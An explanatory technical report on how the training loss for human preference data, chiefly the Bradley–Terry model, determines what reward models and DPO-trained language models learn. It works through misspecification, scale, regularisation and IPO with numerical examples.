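# How the training loss for human preference data shapes what reward models learn

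## What a reward model is and what its training loss assumes about people

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which should reflect how highly people would rate the response. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, use it in place of human judges, who could never read all the text that training produces. It is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgments of its responses and fit a reward model to those judgments. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher.

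RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. For mathematics and code, a computer can often check the answer, and developers train on the result. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that readers of stories care about creativity, pace and plot, which no rule can verify. Developers still pay people to compare responses for this kind of work. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions labelled the roughly 40,000 pairs of responses in the paper's dataset.

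A reward model is usually a language model with a small layer added at the end. This layer turns the network's internal state at the last token of the response into a single number, the score. Some recent reward models instead write a critique before giving a verdict, as the generative models in *EnGRICH* (2026) do. This report covers the losses that fit scores to human labels.

Developers can use a trained reward model to select responses or to train the language model that writes them. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N responses to a prompt and the user gets the one with the highest reward. In rejection sampling, developers select responses the same way, often from 10 to 30 per prompt, and then train the language model to imitate the selected ones. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the language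 model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely, over thousands of batches or more.

### Four ways to record one judgment

Suppose the prompt is "Why do onions make people cry?" Response A explains that cutting an onion releases a gas that irritates the eyes, and adds that chilling the onion first helps. Response B gives the same explanation without the tip. A labeller reads both and slightly prefers A. The form she fills in determines what gets recorded in the training data.

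| Format | Answers on offer | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | A is better; B is better | A is better |
| Choice with a tie option | A is better; B is better; tie | Tie |
| Graded preference | A or B is slightly better, better, or much better | A is slightly better |
| Rating | 1 to 5 for each response separately | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

Her small preference for A shows up in two of the rows but not in the others. This happens often with real labellers. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had people rate two responses to the same prompt from 1 to 5 and also compare them on the six-step graded scale. Among pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, 45.5% still showed a consistent preference for one response. The team left out an "equally good" option so that labellers couldn't avoid choosing and would look for small differences. Other collectors allow ties,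 including Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots. Lambert reports that most developers who collect graded preferences discard the grades before training and keep only which response won.

People disagree about which response is better, whatever the format. In the same dataset, three to five people judged most pairs, and their raw answers had an agreement score of 0.489, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A loss therefore has to include some explanation of why the same two responses get different answers.

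### From an assumption about labellers to a loss

The usual account goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), he described how a person comparing two handwriting specimens has an inner reaction to each, and how these reactions can differ from one occasion to the next. Economists use the same idea for consumer choices. *Logit* (Train, 2012) splits the utility of an option into a part the researcher models and a remainder the researcher treats as random.

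For two responses, this means that the labeller's impression of A is r(A) + ε(A), where r(A) is the reward and ε(A) is noise, and likewise for B. She picks the response with the higher impression. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024), a developer who applies this to language models assumes that every response has one fixed value, and that each labeller judges that value with a personal bias and always gives the same answer. The randomness comes from which labeller happens to get the task. The same formula also follows if all labellers share one view but waver from one occasion to the next, so the formula alone does not distinguish disagreement between people from inconsistency within a person.

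She chooses A when r(A) + ε(A) is greater than r(B) + ε(B). Rearranged, the condition is

ε(B) − ε(A) < r(A) − r(B).

The right-hand side is the reward gap. So the probability that she chooses A is the probability that the difference in noise falls below the gap, and the only thing left to assume is how that difference varies. The Bradley–Terry model assumes a standard logistic distribution, a bell curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal one. The probability that a logistic variable falls below t is σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which gives

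P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = e^(r(A)) / (e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B))).

A logistic difference arises if the two noise terms are independent and each follows a Gumbel distribution, a skewed curve for which the probability of a value below z is exp(−e^(−z)). Course slides from EPFL, the Swiss technical university, state the result, and it takes one line to prove. Fix ε(A) at z, so that the chance of ε(B) falling below z + t is exp(−e^(−z−t)). Then average over z, writing u for e^(−z):

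∫₀^∞ e^(−u) · exp(−u·e^(−t)) du = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Sun and colleagues give empirical fit and mathematical convenience as the reasons for preferring the logistic curve to the normal one. Nobody has observed Gumbel noise in labellers' judgements, and normal noise would give a different link function. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) also derives the formula without assuming noise, as the model that maximises a measure of simplicity under plausible constraints. A good fit to the data is therefore weak evidence that people have noisy utilities.

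Under this formula, a reward gap of 0 gives a 50% chance that a person prefers A. A gap of 1 gives 1/(1 + e^(−1)) = 1/1.368, or 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), convert a probability p back into a reward gap. For 73%, log(0.73/0.27) is 0.99 rather than 1 because the probability was rounded.

Training turns this around. The labels are known and the rewards are not, so the developer looks for the rewards under which the observed labels were most probable. The probability that the assumed model gives to the labels is the likelihood. For many independent labels it is a product of many small numbers, so developers take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and flip the sign so that lower is better. For one forced choice, the resulting negative log-likelihood is

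loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose 100 labellers compare the onion responses and 73 choose A. If the reward model puts the gap at 0, the average loss is 0.69. At a gap of 1, each label for A has a loss of 0.31 and each label for B has a loss of 1.31, for an average of 0.58. At a gap of 3, the average rises to 0.86 because each of the 27 labels for B now has a loss above 3. The average is lowest when the gap equals the log-odds of choosing A, 0.99, so minimizing the loss recovers the share of people who prefer A as well as which response wins.

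This depends on the logarithm. Lambert notes that maximising the average probability of the labels is a different objective. In the example, where 73 of 100 labels favour A, that average is 0.27 + 0.46·σ(gap), which keeps rising as the gap grows. Maximising it would produce a reward model that treats a 73% majority as unanimous.

Real datasets almost never hold 100 labels for one pair. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with the ranking of chatbots on Arena, where visitors made more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models. In reward modelling, a response typically appears in only one comparison, which is too little data to fit a separate score to each response. A reward model instead computes its score from the text, so the labels on one pair also affect the scores of similar pairs. The 73% is then an estimate pooled over many comparisons that the network treats as similar,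 and its quality depends on how well the network generalises.

The same recipe works for the other three label formats. The developer writes down an assumption about how people produce a tie, a grade or a rating, uses it to work out the probability of each possible answer, and minimises the negative logarithm of the probability of the answers people gave. The recipe doesn't check the assumption, and training still produces some reward if it is false.

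### The zero point and the unit of the reward

Comparisons don't determine the overall level of the rewards for a prompt. If responses A and B have rewards of 1 and 0, the loss is the same as if they had 101 and 100, because the gap is 1 in both cases. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states the general rule that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Developers often shift the rewards to average zero for tidiness, but this adds no information.

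The free constant can cause problems when someone compares rewards across prompts. Lambert describes two ways to pick responses for rejection sampling, using an example with five prompts and four responses to each. The first takes the best response to every prompt. The second takes the five highest rewards overall, which in his example includes two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth. Adding 0.5 to all four rewards for the fifth prompt would not change the first selection, but it would bring that prompt's responses to the top of the second. Labels that only compare responses to the same prompt cannot determine whether the original or the raised rewards are right.

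The unit of the reward is a convention. If the labeller's utilities were twice as far apart and her noise twice as wide, she would make the same choices with the same probabilities. The modeller therefore has to choose the width of the noise, usually 1, as Bierlaire notes for choice models in general in *Choice with multiple alternatives*. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) lists a scale of 1 among the assumptions that reduce a more general model of random scores to Bradley–Terry. Once the width is set, the labels determine how far apart the rewards lie. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, mistakenly call the Bradley–Terry reward "scale-free". Doubling a reward gap of 1 raises the predicted share of choices for the higher-reward response from 73% to 88%, a difference that is detectable in the data.

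Because reward gaps are measured relative to the noise in the labels, cleaner labels produce larger gaps. If a pair has a gap of 1 and each single label is replaced by the majority vote of three independent labellers, the vote goes to A 82% of the time. The log-odds of that are about 1.5, so the gap grows by half although the responses haven't changed. Similar clean-up is routine. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues averaged the three closest answers per pair, then dropped pairs with a wide spread and pairs whose average rounded to zero, which raised agreement from 0.489 to 0.878. Rewards from two datasets can therefore differ in scale because of how the labels were cleaned, even if people value the same things.

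### When the size of a gap matters

Whether any of this affects the final language model depends on how developers use the reward. In reinforcement learning they rarely maximise the reward alone, since a language model that drifts too far from its starting point produces text on which the reward model is unreliable. They subtract a penalty for drifting:

average reward − β · KL(π, π₀).

Here π is the policy, the language model being trained, and π(y) is the probability that it gives response y. π₀ is the same model before this stage of training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses drawn from π, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes divergence from π₀.

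This objective has an exact solution. Let q(y) = π₀(y)·e^(r(y)/β)/Z, where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting q turns the objective into −β · KL(π, q) + β · log Z. The second term does not depend on π, and the first is largest when π equals q. The best policy is therefore

π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

Training multiplies the original probability of each response by the exponential of its reward divided by β, then rescales. A constant added to every reward for a prompt cancels out, so the missing zero point doesn't affect the result, but the size of the gap between rewards does. If A and B start out equally likely, β is 0.5 and A's reward is higher by 1, the trained model favours A by e², about 7 to 1. If majority voting has widened that gap to 1.5, the model favours A by e³, about 20 to 1.

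The policy formula also lets developers train a policy without a separate reward model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), Rafailov and colleagues solve the formula for the reward, which gives β·log(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a constant for the prompt. They then put that expression into the Bradley–Terry loss. DPO therefore applies the same loss to a policy, with the same assumption about labellers.

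Best-of-N sampling needs only the order of the rewards, because it picks the highest-scoring response. The same is true of reinforcement learning without the KL penalty at its optimum, as Raheja and Pochhi point out, because all the probability goes to that response. Sun and colleagues conclude that a reward model only has to get the order right, which holds for picking the best response but not for training with a KL penalty, where the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards also matter. The developer can offset a doubling of every reward by doubling β, but no value of β can offset a change that stretches some gaps more than others. With β at 1 and equal starting probabilities, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 make the best response e (about 2.7) times as likely as the second. Rewards of 0, 1 and 4 keep the order but make the best response about 20 times as likely as the second, while the second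 is still about 2.7 times as likely as the third.

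## Working out what a loss converges to when its assumption is wrong

Training produces a reward model whether or not people choose in the way the loss assumes. When no setting of the parameters reproduces how the labels arise, statisticians call the model misspecified. The reward model then can't converge to the truth, but it still converges to a result that depends on both the loss and the data.

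White (1982) set out the general theory in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*. He asked whether the maximum-likelihood estimate still converges as data accumulate when the model is wrong, and whether its limit means anything. He built on earlier work by Robert Berk and by Peter Huber, whose 1967 paper gave broad conditions for convergence.

The limit follows from a short calculation. Let p₀(y) be the true probability of a label y, and let p(y|θ) be its probability under the assumed model with parameters θ. With unlimited data, the average loss is the true average of −log p(y|θ), which splits in two:

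E[−log p(y|θ)] = E[−log p₀(y)] + E[log(p₀(y)/p(y|θ))].

The first term is the unpredictability of the labels themselves, and no choice of θ changes it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth to the model. Minimising the loss therefore minimises the divergence, and the estimate converges to

θ* = the θ that minimises KL(p₀, p_θ).

Statisticians call θ* the pseudo-true value. For a reward model it gives the best-fitting reward.

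This divergence is asymmetric, and the true distribution is its first argument. If 90% of people prefer A and the model predicts 99.9%, the divergence is 0.37. If 99.9% prefer A and the model predicts 90%, it is 0.10. Maximum likelihood therefore penalizes overconfidence much more than underconfidence.

### The sandwich variance

With n labels instead of infinitely many, the estimate scatters around θ*. Fan, Ohn and colleagues (2025), in *Variational bagging*, give its approximate variance for large n:

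variance of the estimate ≈ V⁻¹ D V⁻¹ / n.

V is the average curvature of the loss at θ*, or how steeply the loss rises as the parameters move away. D is the average squared gradient of the loss on a single label, which measures how strongly individual labels shift the estimate in different directions. With several parameters, both are matrices. The estimate varies more when D is larger and less when V is larger. The formula is called the sandwich variance because V⁻¹ appears on both sides of D, which happens because a variance is a squared distance.

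If the assumed model is correct, D equals V and the formula simplifies to the textbook V⁻¹/n. Otherwise the textbook version can be wrong. Suppose a developer fits one number to 100 ratings of a response using half the squared error. This amounts to assuming normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, so V is 1. If the ratings actually have a standard deviation of 1.5, D is 2.25. The textbook standard error is 0.10, while the sandwich formula gives the correct 0.15. White warned that standard significance tests fail in the same way.

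Both formulas treat the labels as independent. When one person labels hundreds of pairs, her labels all reflect her tastes, so the developer has to sum each person's gradients before squaring them. Even then, the sandwich variance only measures how much the estimate scatters around θ*, not whether θ* is the quantity the developer wanted.

### What the common losses recover

The limit is easiest to see when the predictor is unrestricted, meaning it can give a separate answer to every input. Suppose ten people rate a response, and two give it 1, four give it 4 and four give it 5. Each loss below has a different best prediction m.

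| Loss | Best prediction | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss on whether the rating is 4 or higher | The probability | 0.8 |
| Squared error, (y − m)² | The mean | 3.8 |
| Absolute error, the distance between y and m | The median | 4 |
| Quantile loss at level τ: τ(y − m) if y is above m, (1 − τ)(m − y) if y is below | The τ-quantile | 1, for τ = 0.1 |

If p is the true probability and q is the prediction, the average log loss is −p·log q − (1 − p)·log(1 − q), and its slope is zero only at q = p. For absolute error, raising the prediction m slightly increases the loss for every rating below m and decreases it by the same amount for every rating above m, so the two effects cancel when half the ratings lie on each side. The quantile loss weights the two sides unequally, so the effects cancel when a share τ of the ratings lies below m.

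Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016) point out in *Models as Approximations* that absolute error and the quantile loss are also negative log-likelihoods, though of distributions that few people would propose as descriptions of real data. They regard the mean and the median as different quantities, neither of which is a faulty estimate of the other. A developer who switches from squared to absolute error changes what the reward represents. In the example, if the two people who chose 1 had chosen 3 instead, the mean would rise from 3.8 to 4.2, but absolute error would give the same answer.

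### How Bradley–Terry restricts the answer

For comparisons, an unrestricted predictor could assign any number to each pair of responses. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, show that log loss would then recover the log-odds of every pair. A reward model has less freedom, because it must produce each number by subtracting one reward from another. The A–C gap is always the A–B gap plus the B–C gap, so around any three responses the log-odds have to cancel:

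log-odds(A over B) + log-odds(B over C) + log-odds(C over A) = 0.

Real preferences needn't fit the Bradley–Terry model, even when every labeller is consistent and the majority has a clear order. Suppose 70% of labellers rank three responses A, B, C, the other 30% rank them C, B, A, and everyone answers according to their own ranking. Then A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with probability 0.7, which gives log-odds of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of A beating C must equal the sum of the other two, about 1.7, so A would have to beat C 84% of the time. No set of three rewards can therefore reproduce all three probabilities.

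Wills and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry formula can represent a set of preferences if and only if this sum is zero for essentially every triple. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that the formula fits whenever the chosen and rejected responses to each prompt come independently from two separate sources. The reward of a response is then the logarithm of the ratio of how often the first source produces it to how often the second does.

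Some developers build datasets this way on purpose, taking the chosen responses from a strong language model and the rejected ones from a weak one. Suppose the strong model writes A 40% of the time and B 20%, and the weak model writes A 10% and B 20%. Among pairs that contain both, A is the chosen response in 0.08/(0.08 + 0.02), or 80%. The rewards are log 4 = 1.39 for A and 0 for B, and σ(1.39) is 80%, so Bradley–Terry fits exactly. But the reward measures which model probably wrote the response, and no person compared the responses, so an exact fit doesn't guarantee that the reward reflects what people value.

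### Predicted wins equal observed wins

When the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't fit the true choice probabilities, the best-fitting reward trades accuracy on some pairs for accuracy on others. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus a multiple of the average divergence between true and predicted choice probabilities, where each pair is weighted by how often labellers see it (the comparison distribution).

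The compromise has a simple form. For one prompt, let w(i,j) be the share of comparisons between responses i and j, and p(i,j) the probability that people prefer i. The loss is

−Σ w(i,j) · [p(i,j)·log σ(r(i) − r(j)) + (1 − p(i,j))·log σ(r(j) − r(i))],

summed over pairs. The slope of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t). Differentiating with respect to r(i) therefore leaves −w(i,j)·(p(i,j) − σ(r(i) − r(j))) for each opponent j. Setting the total to zero gives

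Σ w(i,j)·σ(r(i) − r(j)) = Σ w(i,j)·p(i,j), summed over the opponents j.

The left side is the number of wins the reward predicts for response i, and the right side is the actual number. The two are equal for every response, although the predictions for individual pairs can be wrong. If every pair is equally common, the reward therefore ranks responses by their Borda score, which is their average chance of winning. The later section on combining people who disagree discusses the merits of the Borda score.

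A neural network doesn't have a free reward for each response, so it satisfies a weaker version. Its final layer usually multiplies a list of features by learned weights. Applying the same derivation to these weights shows that each feature's total over the observed winners equals the total the model predicts for winners. If length were one of the features, a fully trained reward model would correctly predict the average length of winning responses, but it could still be wrong about how often any particular response wins.

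In the three-response example, suppose labellers see all pairs equally often. By symmetry the A–B and B–C gaps are equal, so call each one d. A has 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 wins over its two opponents, which requires σ(d) + σ(2d) = 1.4. The solution is d = 0.58. The fitted model predicts 64% for A over B and 76% for A over C, and the two errors of six points cancel. Other mixtures of pairs give other answers:

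| Comparisons collected | A–B gap | B–C gap | A–C gap | Predicted share for A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs equally often | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.15 | 76% |
| A and C never compared | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.69 | 84% |
| Almost all A against C, the rest split evenly | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.85 | 70% |
| Almost all A against B, the rest split evenly | 0.85 | 0.46 | 1.31 | 79% |

The labellers are the same in every row. If β is 0.5 and the starting probabilities are equal, the policy formula for training with a KL penalty implies that the trained language model would favour A over C by about 10 to 1 in the first row, 30 to 1 in the second and 5 to 1 in the third. Adjusting β could remove these differences, but not the distortion in the last row, where the gap between A and B is nearly twice the gap between B and C although people split 70 to 30 on both pairs.

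The usual checks would show very little of this. The reward orders all three pairs correctly in every row, so its accuracy is 70%, the best possible. With all pairs equally common, its average loss is 0.619, against 0.611 for a predictor that uses the true probabilities. The standard errors don't reveal the problem either. For 1,000 comparisons spread evenly over the pairs, the textbook and sandwich formulas both give the A–B gap a standard error of about 0.09. With 100,000 comparisons the standard error falls to 0.009, but the value the gap converges to can still be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.85, depending on which pairs the developer collected.

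### The target depends on where the data fall

The same effect occurs in ordinary regression. *Assumption Lean Regression* (Berk, Buja and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it by fitting a straight line to a curved relationship. The fitted line is steeper when more of the data lie where the curve is steep. When the true relationship is straight, the fit converges to the same line wherever the data lie.

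Their hypothetical case is a study of income and education in one industry. Income depends on education in the same curved way for men and women, but the two groups differ in how much education they have. An analyst who fits a straight line to each group finds different slopes and may conclude that employers reward men's and women's education differently. Someone who trains reward models on two preference datasets could make the same mistake by reading a difference between the models as a difference in values, when it could come entirely from which responses the collectors paired.

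Buja and colleagues call a fitted quantity well specified if it doesn't depend on the distribution of the inputs, which for a reward model are the prompts and pairs that labellers see. The reward gap between A and B is not well specified, because it takes three different values in the table above. Buja and colleagues also show that misspecification adds a second source of random error. Estimates ordinarily vary between samples because labels are noisy, but under misspecification they also vary because each sample contains a different mix of inputs.

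The definition suggests checking the reward model by refitting it with the pairs weighted differently and seeing whether the gaps change. A change larger than sampling error is evidence that something in the model is wrong, but it doesn't show what.

### A wrong formula and too small a class of rewards

Two faults can produce such a change. In the example above, the formula is wrong, and no set of rewards reproduces the labels, however large the network is. In other cases, people do choose according to Bradley–Terry, but the network cannot express the rewards they use.

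Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, analyse the second fault in DPO, where the policy itself implies the reward. A policy with limited parameters can imply only some rewards. They prove that DPO picks the implied reward closest to the true one in KL divergence, weighting each pair by how often it occurs in the data. (They call this a reverse KL projection, but their formula has the truth first, as ordinary maximum likelihood does.)

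Their example has three responses, X, Y and Z, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ, which makes the probabilities of X, Y and Z proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Up to a constant, its implied rewards are α, −α and 0, where α = βθ. X and Y can't both have a higher implied reward than Z, as they do in the true rewards, so no value of α gives the true rewards.

If nearly all comparisons are X against Z, DPO matches their true gap of 1 by setting α to 1. The implied rewards for X, Y and Z are then 1, −1 and 0, which puts Y last even though it is the best response. With β at 1 and a policy that starts out choosing evenly among the three, the average true reward falls from 1 to 0.85. If nearly all comparisons are X against Y, α goes to −0.5 and Y correctly comes first. Both cases have infinitely many labels that follow Bradley–Terry perfectly, and they differ only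 in the mix of pairs. Here, changing that mix reverses the order of the implied rewards as well as altering the gaps between them.

A larger class of rewards would fix this. Gopalan and colleagues enlarge the class by giving each training response an adjustable offset, with a penalty that keeps the offsets from changing which policy is optimal. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model, on a general preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. The original model got 25% right, the DPO version 27% and the version with offsets 39%. Their theory predicts this gain, but the experiment doesn't establish how much of it comes from removing misspecification, since the offsets also change training in other ways.

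Wills and colleagues bound the combined effect of both faults. The extra loss of the best available reward, compared with an unrestricted predictor, is at most a term for limited capacity plus one twenty-fourth of the average squared triangle sum. Larger networks can bring the capacity term as close to zero as desired, but they don't reduce the triangle term. If choice probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, the triangle term also puts a lower bound on the loss.

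Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split the extra loss exactly into two parts instead of bounding it. The embedding loss is the information lost when the network gives two different responses the same features, and so the same reward. The agreement cost is the loss that remains because no reward fits the preferences between responses with different features. They argue that richer features lower the embedding loss but tend to raise the agreement cost, so a larger representation can be worse.

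The paper's own example supports only part of this. Three responses beat each other in a cycle, each with probability 2/3. With one feature, the network cannot distinguish the first and third responses. With two features, it distinguishes all three, but the log-odds around the cycle add up to 3·log 2, or 2.08. The best reward is then the same for every response. The extra loss works out to 0.057 per comparison in both cases, but it is all embedding loss with one feature and all agreement cost with two.

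A larger representation can't raise the total if it contains everything in the smaller one, the final layer is unrestricted and data are unlimited, because the reward model can ignore the added features. Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total at an intermediate size, in synthetic data and in three real datasets on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. Those results must reflect some departure from the ideal conditions, such as limited data or imperfect training. They are a reason to test several sizes, but not evidence that extra information is itself harmful.

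### How much a wrong model of people distorts the reward

A developer who believes that people have true rewards in mind but express them imperfectly may also want to know how far the reward that best fits the labels is from the true ones. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies this for demonstrations, where a person performs a task and an algorithm infers the goal from her actions.

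Hong and colleagues first show that, for any dataset of actions on a continuous scale, they can construct a person whose behaviour is as close as desired to the assumed model but whose inferred reward has a squared error of more than half the largest possible value. This person strongly favours tiny intervals around exactly the actions in the dataset, and only when her reward is the true one. The intervals are too narrow to affect the overall divergence, but they determine which reward makes the data most likely. Hong and colleagues consider such a person implausible. The construction also needs a continuous scale, so it does not apply directly to a forced choice, which has only two possible labels.

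Their second result limits the damage when the log-likelihood is strongly concave, meaning that the loss curves upward by at least some constant c everywhere. With unlimited data, the argument takes two steps. Let θ₀ stand for the true reward parameters and θ* for the fitted ones. Because θ* minimises the loss, the loss at θ₀ is higher by at least (c/2) times the squared distance between them. That difference is at most the divergence between the real person and the assumed model at θ₀, since no prediction can have a lower loss than the truth. So

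squared distance between θ* and θ₀ ≤ (2/c) · KL(real person, assumed model).

The error is at most proportional to the square root of the divergence, so using a model of people with a quarter of the divergence halves the upper bound on the error.

Hong and colleagues tested the relationship in small grid mazes and in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. They simulated people who underestimate the chance of slipping or care too much about immediate rewards, and they trained a model to imitate ten real players. Reward errors were small when the divergence was small, and they shrank as the assumed human model got closer to the imitation model. The evidence is encouraging but narrow, because the unknown reward was a single number in each test, such as the position of the landing pad.

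For Bradley–Terry, the constant c depends on how lopsided the preferences are. The curvature of the loss for one pair is σ(gap)·(1 − σ(gap)), which is 0.25 at a gap of 0, 0.045 at a gap of 3 and 0.007 at a gap of 5. The factor 2/c therefore grows from 8 to 44 to about 300. If 99% of people prefer one response, the reward gap is 4.6, and if 99.9% prefer it, the gap is 6.9, so changing fewer than one label in a hundred moves the reward by 2.3. Near an even split, the same change would move it by about 0.04, so a few wrong labels distort the reward most on pairs where people almost all agree.

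## Fitting a reward to forced choices between two responses

For a forced choice, the Bradley–Terry loss is −log σ(d), where d is the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one. Training lowers this loss in many small steps, each of which moves the parameters in the direction opposite to the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

### What one training step does

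The slope of −log σ(d) is −(1 − σ(d)), so

gradient of the loss = −(1 − σ(d)) · gradient of (r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The factor 1 − σ(d) is the probability that the current model gives to the answer the labeller didn't choose. At a gap of 0 it is 0.5. If the model already scores the chosen answer 3 higher than the other, the factor is 0.047, and at 5 higher it is 0.007, so the pair hardly changes the model. If the model scores the chosen answer 3 lower, the factor is 0.953, and it never exceeds 1 however large the error.

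The other factor depends on the network. The final layer computes the reward as w·h, where h is the list of features for a response and w is the list of learned weights. A step of size η adds η·(1 − σ(d))·(h(chosen) − h(rejected)) to w, which raises the pair's gap by η·(1 − σ(d)) times the squared distance between the two lists of features. If two pairs are equally misranked but the features of one are ten times as far apart, its gradient for w is ten times as long and the step raises its gap a hundred times as much.

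Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) analyse this effect in *When Distance Distracts*. The proportionality to distance is exact for the final layer, but for the rest of the network they prove only an upper bound, under a smoothness assumption. On RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, they found that among pairs with nearly equal reward gaps, gradients were larger when the responses were further apart. Reasoning pairs, such as a correct program and a copy with one bug, were closest together and had the smallest gradients.

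Their remedy multiplies each pair's loss by the recent average distance divided by the pair's own distance. They trained two small language models as reward models on two datasets of 80,000 pairs each. Accuracy on reasoning pairs rose by 3 to 8 points in all four combinations of model and dataset, and average accuracy rose by 1 to 2 points. Accuracy fell on some other kinds of pairs. In one combination, it fell from 86.0% to 83.8% on ordinary chat.

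The long gradients are the correct derivatives of the likelihood, although Xie and colleagues call the effect a bias. If the model were correctly specified, reweighting the pairs would not change the best-fitting reward, so the gains must come from limited data, incomplete training or misspecification. If the model is misspecified, the method also changes what the reward converges to. The method gives more weight to pairs whose responses are close. That is appropriate when the responses differ by a subtle bug, but not when they are near-duplicates that labellers can't tell apart.

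### When no finite reward fits best

If nine of ten people prefer A to B, the best gap is log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. If all ten prefer A, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap is best. The gap grows more slowly as training continues, because the factor 1 − σ(d) shrinks. With small constant steps on the gap itself, going from 0 to 6 takes about 18 times as many steps as going from 0 to 3, and going from 0 to 9 takes about 370 times as many. The final gap therefore depends on when training stops.

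With more than two responses, the pattern of wins determines whether a finite fit exists. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) starts from a condition that Ford proved in 1957. All the gaps are finite if and only if, however the responses are split into two groups, each group won at least one comparison against the other. This is equivalent to being able to get from every response to every other by following arrows drawn from the winner to the loser of each comparison. If A beats B and B beats C, the best fit has infinite gaps. Adding one win for C over A makes every gap finite, because the arrows then form a loop.

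Butler and Whelan also show what happens when the condition fails. If arrows lead from one response to another but not back, the fitted probability that the first wins is 1. If arrows lead both ways, the probability is strictly between 0 and 1. If they lead neither way, every probability fits the data equally well. For example, if A beats B in six of ten comparisons and both always beat C, the fitted reward for A is 0.41 higher than for B, and the reward for C is infinitely far below both.

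Most responses in a preference dataset appear in only one comparison. If each response had its own reward, the fitted gap between the two responses in such a comparison would be infinite. A network shares parameters between responses, so the condition for an infinite fit is different. If some choice of final-layer weights ranks every training pair correctly, no finite weights minimize the loss, because doubling those weights doubles every gap and lowers the loss. This happens with any network large enough to fit every label, even if people would split 73 to 27 on each pair, because the dataset contains only one vote per pair.

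### Keeping the gaps finite

Early stopping halts training before the gaps grow large, usually when the loss on held-out comparisons stops improving. Regularisation adds a penalty on large rewards or parameters. If a developer adds 0.05·d², where d is the reward gap, to the total loss on ten labels, a unanimous vote gives a gap of 3.36, and nine votes out of ten give 1.99 instead of the 2.20 they would give without the penalty. With a penalty ten times as strong, the gaps are 1.63 and 1.24. The developer's choice of penalty therefore determines how much larger the gap is for a unanimous winner than for a 90% winner.

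Infinite gaps do more damage in DPO, where the policy itself implies the reward. An infinite gap means that the policy never produces the rejected response, whatever the value of β, so the KL penalty no longer restrains it. Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) in 2023 to avoid this. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives their objective, which replaces the reward with a probability of winning:

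average probability of beating a response from a fixed policy − τ · KL(π, π₀).

The best policy multiplies π₀(y) by the exponential of y's chance of winning divided by τ. Because that chance lies between 0 and 1, training can favour one response over another by a factor of at most e^(1/τ). For labelled pairs, the objective leads to a squared loss:

loss = (h − 1/(2τ))², where h = log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)).

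Here h serves as the reward gap. If a share p of people prefer A to B, and the gap is now taken as A minus B, the average loss is p·(h − 1/(2τ))² + (1 − p)·(h + 1/(2τ))². The minimum is at h = (2p − 1)/(2τ), which is finite even when p is 1. The same loss can also train a separate reward model. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) treats the logistic and squared losses as functions of the gap z, with −log σ(z) for the first and (z − 1/2)² for the second.

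*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticises IPO for giving every pair the same target reward gap, which weakens the signal from easy pairs and exaggerates it for hard ones. This criticism is accurate when the network fits each label separately. When the network pools similar pairs, opposing labels partly cancel, so the learned gap shrinks as disagreement grows. IPO's squared loss also reduces the gap for a correctly ranked pair when it exceeds the target, which the Bradley–Terry loss never does.

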